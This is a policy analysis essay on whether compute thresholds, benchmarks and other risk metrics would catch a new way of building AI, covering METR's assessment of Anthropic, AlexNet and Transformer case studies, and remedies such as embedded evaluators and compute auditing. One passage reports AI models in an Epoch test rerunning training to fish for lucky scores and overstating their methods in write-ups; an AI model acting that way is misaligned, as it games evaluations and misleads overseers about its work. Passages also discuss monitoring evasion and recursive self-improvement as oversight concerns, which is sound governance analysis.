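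METR also made its own estimate of the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the result as about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Given that range, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, so a public statement that progress was "not yet" twice as fast gave a false impression of precision, even if it accurately described the company's central estimate.

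Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and in its early November filing it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) read METR's findings and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably met the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. An expectation can give earlier warning than any test of an existing model, but it also gives the company more control over when to announce that it has crossed the threshold. Cotra's reading of the evidence seems reasonable, since METR's central estimate was about two and the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. But the lower end of METR's range is well below two, so Anthropic could still argue that it had not observed a doubling.

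Outsiders can't settle the disagreement with the public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

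Meeting the threshold brings stronger requirements for outside review but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training new models. The company also plans ambitious security research and closer monitoring of its own AI development. It has promised to delay development if it can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but in the clearest case this promise applies only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic presents its wider recommendations as standards for the whole industry and doesn't commit to following them if other companies don't.

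The threshold would also be less useful for a new kind of AI than its wording suggests. The comparison Mowshowitz reports uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. If Anthropic moved its best researchers to an unfamiliar design that did badly on the index's benchmarks, the index could show progress slowing while the new system improved quickly.

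## How would a new way of learning show up in the numbers?

One way to judge today's metrics is to apply them to past changes of direction in AI. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the leading contest for recognizing objects in photographs. The field soon dropped the older approach, in which engineers designed the visual features a program looked for. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. These are the closest recent precedents for a different way of learning, though neither was a complete break, since neural networks date from the 1950s.

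### Would anyone have flagged AlexNet or the Transformer?

No law set a compute threshold in those years, so the test has to use a substitute. One option is the EU's current threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A fairer option is a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run up to that point.

AlexNet's compute has to be worked out indirectly. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017. A forum post by alexlyzhov (2021), *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That gives:

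AlexNet ≈ (2 × 10^23) ÷ 300,000 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

AlexNet's training compute was about 15 million times below the European threshold, but it was a lot for 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that record-setting runs between 2009 and 2016 went from about 6 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) treats AlexNet as the largest experiment of its time. The moving threshold would therefore have flagged it, if anyone had known about the run. AlexNet's developers trained it on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week.

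The Transformer is a clear example of a new kind of AI that a compute threshold would have missed. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described two main versions, the larger of which took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. AlphaGo Zero, a few months later, took almost 10,000 times as much. Some rival translation systems had used up to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 50 times as much as the Transformer, so even a threshold at a tenth of their maximum would have missed it.

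Benchmarks showed the change better, at least for AlexNet. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet got 15.3% of the images wrong and the runner-up 26.2%, a gap that was obvious from the scores alone.

The Transformer's first scores were harder to interpret. Researchers rated translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The large Transformer scored 28.4 on English to German, two points above the best earlier result, which came from several models combined. On English to French, it beat the best earlier result by only half a point, and the smaller Transformer scored below every rival that Vaswani and colleagues listed.

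Other designs were setting records too. A month earlier, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) had reported gains of 0.5 points on English to German and 1.9 on English to Romanian with a convolutional network. The next spring, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) described an improved version of the older recurrent design, which reads text one word at a time. It scored 28.49, slightly ahead of the large Transformer. A regulator who investigated every record would have looked at three designs in a year, only one of which became dominant. Investigating only gains of about two points would hardly have narrowed the list.

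| | AlexNet (2012) | Transformer (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 7 × 10^17 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Largest run for comparison | Probably AlexNet itself | AlphaGo Zero, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Benchmark result | 15.3% error, against 26.2% for the runner-up | 28.4 BLEU, against 26.36 for the best earlier system |
| Flagged by a 10^25 threshold? | No | No |
| Flagged at a tenth of the largest run? | Yes | No |
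| Flagged by the benchmark? | Yes, clearly | Yes, along with designs that faded |

The most informative number about the Transformer was its training compute. The smaller version beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system after training with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about a twenty-third of the compute used for that system. Vaswani and colleagues published the compute figures next to the scores, so the evidence was public, but a ranking by score alone would have left it out.

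The compute threshold looks better as a way to catch powerful systems than as a way to catch new ideas. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation that GPT-3, the large Transformer that OpenAI released in 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A threshold set at a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's compute would have raised a false alarm over that Go program in 2017 and missed the Transformer, but it would have caught GPT-3. The Transformer took little compute to invent and far more to turn into a system with broad abilities. The main dispute is whether the next invention will also need large amounts of compute to reach that point.

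### Alexander's view: the trend resumes

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who dismiss the risks of advanced AI because they think language models will never reach human level without a new paradigm. He accepts this for the sake of argument, but says a new paradigm might arrive soon and change little.

For the timing he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The usual formula for a state of affairs that has lasted a years is:

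chance that it lasts at least t more years = a ÷ (a + t)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a one-in-four chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives the same chance within about five years. These estimates are weak because the rule uses no information about AI except the date of the last advance. Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter because the number of researchers has grown so fast.

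His argument about scale matters more for metrics. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. They have now built the data centers, so a large laboratory that believed in a new method could quickly give it as much compute as it needed. He also expects laboratories to ignore new paradigms as long as language models keep improving with scale. If those improvements stopped, he expects laboratories would spend a few confused months trying out existing ideas. Progress would then continue where language models had left off, at the same rate.

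Some historical evidence supports this. CSET's *AI and Compute* describes the growth in compute as "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, even though the largest models moved from playing games to generating text during that period. But how smooth the growth looks depends on which systems one counts. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for record-setting models doubled about once a year from 2015 to 2022 with AlphaGo Zero and a related program included, and noticeably faster without them.

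On Alexander's view, a compute threshold would still work after a paradigm change, because the first powerful systems would come from large training runs at companies that regulators already watch. But regulators would have less time to react. GPT-3 came three years after the Transformer, and a lab with idle data centers might make similar progress with a new paradigm in months.

### Byrnes's view: a small system with little warning

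Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects almost the opposite. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human brain has. As evidence that this core exists, he cites the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He thinks researchers will eventually work out how the brain learns, and that this will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

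Three of his guesses, if they are right, would be a problem for anyone relying on current metrics. He expects that a developer could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. Once a system first seems relevant, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He also expects this to take at most two calendar years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run produces both the first relevant system and superintelligence.

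The largest training runs in Sevilla and colleagues' data reached about 10^24 FLOP by 2022. A thousandth of that, about 10^21 FLOP, would be 10,000 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 100 times below its lower figure for general-purpose models. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system once the method was known.

Benchmarks would give little warning either. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so for a long time it would do nothing that language models didn't already do better. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player, and very little more to go far beyond it. He expects the new kind of AI to stay obscure until shortly before it becomes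 dangerous, and thinks its developers may never release an early version.

The cortex shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but the first working copy may still be inefficient. Byrnes's estimate of one graphics card depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

A commenter named Ryan makes this objection in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weaker versions to come first, on much bigger clusters, and developers to combine them with language models. He thinks somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Ryan also disputes the comparison with board games. Programs took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and he estimates that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond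 the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

A slow climb alone would not push a superhuman system over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, however. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system needs 10^21 FLOP and Ryan is right about the climb, the superhuman system would need between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If early versions were also a thousand times less efficient than the brain, as in Ryan's example, the range would rise to between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold. So the efficiency of the first versions matters more for compute thresholds than the speed of the climb does.

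Another commenter adds that evolution works step by step, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful on their own. If so, researchers who copied some of the parts should get some of the benefit. A further reply points out that the order may matter. People developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes doubts that the parts would help language models, because he thinks developers already know about the ones that could.

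### How much compute past inventions needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, offers evidence on where a new method could come from. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run.

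He then asked which innovations would have been possible under strict limits on compute or hardware. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that were standard for training in 2023. A small group with one server could therefore have developed many of the methods in today's models, and no current threshold would have covered its work.

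The figures leave out failed experiments and later work to check that a method holds up at scale, so they understate how much compute researchers used. But the researchers had plenty of compute and might have managed with less. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold each year, and Barnett projects that the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 if this continues.

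This supports Byrnes on where an invention might happen, but it is little evidence of how much compute a dangerous system built on that invention would need. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, which is more relevant to that question.

In their experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the older LSTM's compute to reach modest performance and a twenty-ninth to reach better performance, while most other improvements helped about equally at every size. They estimate the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they get 352-fold for an early version of the Transformer. Their networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large budgets are uncertain. But the pattern supports Alexander's view, because the companies with the most compute gained the most from the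 new design.

It also means that small experiments can hide an important invention. Suppose a new method starts out half as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^18 FLOP, and its relative efficiency doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Efficiency relative to the old method |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.5 |
| 10^20 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 2 |
| 10^24 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 8 |

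A university group would see the method fail at 10^18 and might stop there, even though it would give a large company an eightfold advantage. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no example. Such a method would closely resemble Christensen's small disk drives, except that only organizations able to pay for large runs could discover its advantage.

A single change of design, from LSTMs to Transformers, can't establish a rule, and both designs learn by predicting text. Byrnes notes that they turn compute into performance at different rates, and infers that the curves for language models may be irrelevant to a very different algorithm. That inference is fair, but it only removes a reason to expect the next method to need as much compute as language models do. It doesn't show that the next method will need little.

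### Can AI find the next method?

If AI systems could invent new ways of learning, a new paradigm might arrive sooner than the history of human research suggests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI systems can do this. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and asked two AI models that had never seen the paper describing it to come up with something equally good. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

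GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and the model seems to have copied it from earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method had no real effect. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were.

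The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither fully matched it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. This suggests that implementing an idea was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one.

Epoch tested only one technique, which was modest compared with the Transformer. The LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a more favorable result from a contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings such as training length. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Together, these sources suggest that AI is speeding up the improvement of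 existing methods more than the search for new ones. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast, so this could change within a year.

The test also shows that a compute threshold would capture little of such a search. If the chips were H100s, which execute about 10^15 operations per second, 3,000 hours would come to at most about 10^22 FLOP.

### Four candidates

Several lines of research are aimed at something language models lack. Their published results are mostly small, so they are better evidence of what the metrics would record today than of which approach will succeed.

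World models learn to predict what will happen next in a physical or simulated scene, including how an action would change it. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. The network has about a billion parameters. If it had divided each second of video into 1,000 tokens and gone through everything once, the usual formula would give:

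6 × (1 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

A developer would have to scale this up about 500-fold to reach 10^25. A large company could plausibly do that, since video is plentiful and bigger networks are an obvious next step. World models would therefore fit Alexander's expectations well.

Continual learning means that a system keeps changing its parameters, or some lasting memory, while people use it. In November 2025 Google researchers presented Hope, a design whose parts update at different speeds. A version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, predicted text better than a Transformer of the same size. Its training took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, but the total would keep growing for a system that learned during use. If a model with 100 billion parameters learned from 10 billion tokens a day, it would use 6 × 10^21 FLOP daily and take about four and a half years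 to add 10^25 FLOP. With a hundred times as many tokens, it would take 17 days. When the law began to apply would therefore depend on how much people used the system.

Very small recursive networks pass a problem through the same few layers many times, improving a draft answer with each pass. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described one, the Tiny Recursive Model, in *Less is More*. With 7 million parameters, it solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of finding the rule behind patterns in colored grids, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored several large language models of the time. Training took about three days on four H100s, so it can't have used more than 10^21 FLOP. This is evidence that a system trained with little compute can beat systems trained with far more on a respected benchmark. But the model learned only that kind of puzzle and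 can't read a question, so it is far from the general learner that Byrnes fears.

Brain-like AI, the fourth candidate, has no comparable result. Byrnes notes that simulations of theories about the cortex are still toy models without practical uses.

| Candidate | Compute so far | Would it cross 10^25 FLOP? | Would current tests register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | About 2 × 10^22 (V-JEPA 2, rough estimate) | Probably, if large companies scale it up | Robotics tests would. Tests of hacking or biology would not, unless the system could also use language or software |
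| Continual learning | About 8 × 10^20 (Hope) | Possibly, but perhaps long after release | Yes on the day of the test, but not what it learns afterwards |
| Small recursive networks | At most 10^21 (Tiny Recursive Model) | No | Puzzle benchmarks would. Tests of dangerous abilities would not |
| Brain-like AI | No working system | Not if Byrnes is right | Only shortly before it became dangerous, if Byrnes is right |

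Laboratories could also combine these approaches. If a system used a language model, planned with a world model and kept learning after deployment, its language model alone would almost certainly put it over the compute threshold, and the system would do well on current tests. Both metrics would miss combinations that don't include a language model.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls a dramatically more efficient paradigm speculative but warns that it could make training thresholds obsolete. He classifies its effect on governments' ability to restrain AI as almost impossible to reverse, presumably because nobody can take back a method once others know it.

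### Which early signs would tell the two views apart?

A single benchmark record would settle very little, as the translation scores of 2017 show. Researchers would learn more by training a promising method at several sizes and comparing its efficiency with a language model's at each one. If the method became competitive only in large runs, the companies with the most compute would have the advantage, as Alexander expects. If it instead used a few chips to do something no language model could do, the result would fit Byrnes's view better, especially if the ability carried over to tasks unlike those in its training.

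The speed of learning is another sign. Byrnes points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar remote-operated robot within hours, without anyone doing a research project first. A new system that learned unrelated skills from similarly little practice would support his view, even if its scores were still poor. Most benchmarks measure how well a system performs but not how much experience it needed.

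Developers' choices would also provide evidence. Ryan expects them to combine the new method with language models and get useful products early, whereas Byrnes suspects that adding imitation would hold the new method back. Several years of steadily improving hybrids, trained on large clusters, would count heavily against Byrnes. It would also count against him if language models did something he says they never will, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

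A stall in language models would be harder to interpret, because it is consistent with both views. What happened next would be better evidence. Alexander predicts a few months of confusion followed by progress at the old rate, so a long plateau would suggest that laboratories had no good replacement ready.

Most of the time there will be no sign, which is weak evidence for either side. If the chance that a year passes without a notable result from a new paradigm is 80% on Alexander's view and 90% on Byrnes's, a year without one would shift the odds toward Byrnes by a factor of only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. It would take about six such years in a row to double the odds.

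## What would make risk metrics harder to overtake?

Regulators have to choose rules before anyone knows whether Alexander or Byrnes is right about the next way of building AI. Most remedies proposed in 2026 respond to failures that had already happened, especially capable models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each remedy would help with the four ways a metric can fail.

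| Remedy | Threshold drifts out of date | Capability comes from an uncounted input | Companies game the number | Danger lies where nobody tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or update the threshold | Yes, for a few years | No | No | No |
| Regulate large developers, whatever they build | Yes | Yes, inside those companies | Partly | No |
| Combine several measures | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Place outside assessors in companies | Yes | Yes, inside those companies | Partly | Partly |
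| Require incident reports | No | No | No | Yes, after the event |
| Verify how companies use compute | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Watch technologies that look inferior | No | Partly | No | Partly |

### Moving the number

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the best-known proposal for a lower threshold, as part of a plan for federal law. The law would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

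A draft bill that Anthropic wrote along these lines leaked in October. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argued compliance costs would favor the richest laboratories.

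Sacks is right that fixed costs are a bigger burden for small firms. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 20% of a company's revenue at $10 million and 0.4% at $500 million. But Anthropic's June plan exempts the smaller company unless it spends over $1 billion on research. Anthropic describes the draft bill as a translation of that plan, so the bill probably has a similar exemption. Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because many ordinary software companies may one day earn $500 million from AI, and they could easily afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler priced at about $7 million. His comparison with leading models looks weaker since McCandlish's disclosure four days later, because the gap is less than tenfold for most of this year's Claude models.

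Transformer defended compute thresholds on the assumption that they would rise slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers would ever have to comply. A threshold that follows a fixed level of capability has to fall instead, and it can't fall for long without reaching very small developers. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 4.2-fold a year:

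3 × 2^(1/2.1) ≈ 4.2

time for the cost to fall from $7 million to $70,000 = ln 100 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 3.2 years

Thousands of groups could afford $70,000, and a size test would exempt nearly all of them. A lower threshold therefore gives regulators a few more years of useful coverage, mainly of companies they already know.

The European Union can change its threshold more easily than California can. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that the Commission can amend the threshold through secondary legislation, and that the AI Act lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The EU also lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which makes false alarms less harmful. The Commission's power to designate a model on other criteria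 is the only tool in the four laws that could cover a system far below the threshold. But it applies only to general-purpose models, and someone has to notice the model first.

### Regulating the company

Another remedy is to regulate developers instead of sorting their models. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment and suggested heavy spending on AI research as one possible trigger. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the list of contributors in Ziosi's report.) Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* also proposed setting the scope by company size, with example cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending.

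A rule that covers any company spending $1 billion a year on research would apply however little compute the company's best model took. It could also cover unreleased systems and unusual experiments. In 2017, the rule would probably have covered Google, whose researchers invented the Transformer with too little compute to reach any threshold. But it would have missed AlexNet, which three researchers at the University of Toronto built in 2012.

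The rules differ most for small systems and small companies. These four developers are hypothetical:

| System | EU AI Act | Anthropic's June plan | Rule for companies spending over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model from a large company, 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New kind of system inside a large company, 10^21 FLOP | Only by designation, if it counts as general-purpose | Partly: the company's risk report must include it if the company uses it internally and it is substantially riskier | Covered |
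| Language model from a start-up spending $50 million a year, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New kind of system from a start-up spending $5 million a year, 10^21 FLOP | Only by designation, if it counts as general-purpose | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row is the case of concern in disruption theory, and rules based on company size deliberately exclude it. Whether that exclusion matters depends on who is right in the dispute between Alexander and Byrnes. A rule for big spenders will cover new methods in time if they become powerful only in large training runs, but not if one graphics card is enough.

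Christensen's advice to develop disruptive products in a small, separate unit creates another loophole. A large laboratory that followed it could, without meaning to avoid the law, put its most unusual research in an affiliate whose spending is far below any limit. To close the loophole, a regulator would have to add up the spending of the whole group.

Small developers can also test their own models. *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy for a developer with less advanced models, sets cautious limits on simple benchmark scores and applies stricter measures to any model that exceeds them. The developer also forecasts how much training compute would take its models past the limits, and checks that the models haven't been specially trained on biological data. Checking the training data could catch a narrow virus-design model that written exams would miss. The compute forecast is less likely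 to help with a new method, because a trend fitted to one design is a poor guide to another. Such policies cost little, but start-ups have no duty to write one.

### Using several measures

Kaplan proposed three measures for deciding how fast to proceed: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to AI research. He wants to avoid AI systems building their own successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. McCandlish similarly said that regulation should account for what models can do and how far AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run, according to 凤凰网.

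How much a combination helps depends on the rule for combining. Suppose each of three tests misses 30% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a system if any test is positive | 0.3^3 ≈ 3% | 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27% |
| Flag a system only if all three are positive | 1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66% | 0.1^3 = 0.1% |

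A developer would prefer the second rule, and a cautious regulator would prefer the first. But the low miss rate in the first row depends on the tests' errors being independent, and a new kind of AI could defeat several tests for the same reason. For instance, a system that used no language would do badly on a general capability index and leave no written reasoning to check for evasion. If all three tests missed the same systems, the miss rate would stay at 30%.

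AI's contribution to research is the measure least tied to one kind of model, but it is becoming harder to estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

Regulators could also count the compute used after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and judged that the technology needed for 15 of them was already in commercial use. One option is to make cloud providers identify and keep records on customers who use large amounts of inference, as some researchers have proposed for training. Ansari's ratings assume a cooperative provider and a user of low to medium ability. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running its own system, and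 they are much less effective when people run a model on their own hardware. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run does.

The Center for Data Innovation would replace the fixed compute threshold with a legal definition that changes with the technology. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's AI testing body, to write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. It also wants the number of models covered to stay relatively small. It cites Epoch AI's projection that over 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, and warns that developers can copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one at a fraction of the cost.

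Those two aims may conflict. If a model can help a novice make a weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when dozens of others may have the same ability. A definition based on danger would cover them all, while one based on the frontier would stop covering the older model because better ones exist. The second approach means less paperwork for companies, but it repeats the mistake of judging a technology by its rank instead of by what its users need.

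### Watching from inside

Someone inside a laboratory may hear about a new method before it has a score on any benchmark. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff. *An update on independent evaluators* compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

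An assessor whose agreed scope covers the main models but not a small team in another building could miss the same new paradigm that standard tests miss. Redaction also weakens assessments. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, but readers still couldn't check the conclusions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. His other principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Hashim and colleagues report that California's recent proposals include independent monitors in laboratories.

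Some safety advocates objected to the role that Anthropic's draft bill gave outside evaluators. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the complaint that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory would probably be the government's only way to see inside it.

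Anthropic anticipated part of this problem in its June plan, calling it "evaluator shopping". It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment seems better than letting the company choose, though it requires more qualified evaluators than exist today. OpenAI's plan would give much of the work to the government, making CAISI the main public institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would also override state laws, after writing their main provisions into federal law.

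Incident reports can expose a danger that nobody thought to test for, because they start from something that went wrong. Ziosi's report predicts that serious incidents will become more frequent and recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about them. Anthropic's June plan would require a report within 15 days, but its definition of a critical safety incident is almost the same as SB 53's, so OpenAI would probably still not have had to report the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said it is "probably time to re-evaluate" the risk thresholds that the draft bill took from California law. A broader rule could follow aviation, where authorities also collect reports of near misses. It would produce far more reports, and officials would need a way to sort them.

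### Verifying what companies do with their chips

The AI Futures Project has proposed a way to monitor all of a company's computing. Under the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company would log every job on its chips, measure the use of different chips in a common unit, and separate work that improves AI capabilities from everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. With each disclosure, it would also describe a random sample of projects, 30 for example, that it had classed as not improving capabilities. In one illustrative breakdown, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.

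These totals would include experiments and internal inference, which thresholds for a single training run leave out. Some companies already publish part of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the company's agents.

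The AI Futures Project's plan is mainly meant to slow development. On the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They say the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

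Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version wouldn't withstand a determined company. They worry most that a company would use chips outside the accounts or label capabilities research as something else. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a million H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed could still hide a large amount in two weeks:

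60,000 chips × (0.4 × 10^15) FLOP per second × (1.2 × 10^6) seconds ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly three times the European threshold and about 29,000 times the 10^21 FLOP implied by Byrnes's guess. The disclosure could show whether a company had halved its research, but it probably wouldn't reveal a small experiment with a new way of learning.

Westover and Sheffield's (2026) classification in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* has a similar limit. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave out work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. This is reasonable for slowing down language models, but it overlooks the possibility of a method that is powerful because it needs little computation.

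### Protection that doesn't require a warning

Some remedies would still work if every metric missed the system. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than an approval regime. Europe's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability doesn't depend on a compute threshold and can apply to a company of any size. But a start-up with $5 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit deters it less than it would Google. Compensation also comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

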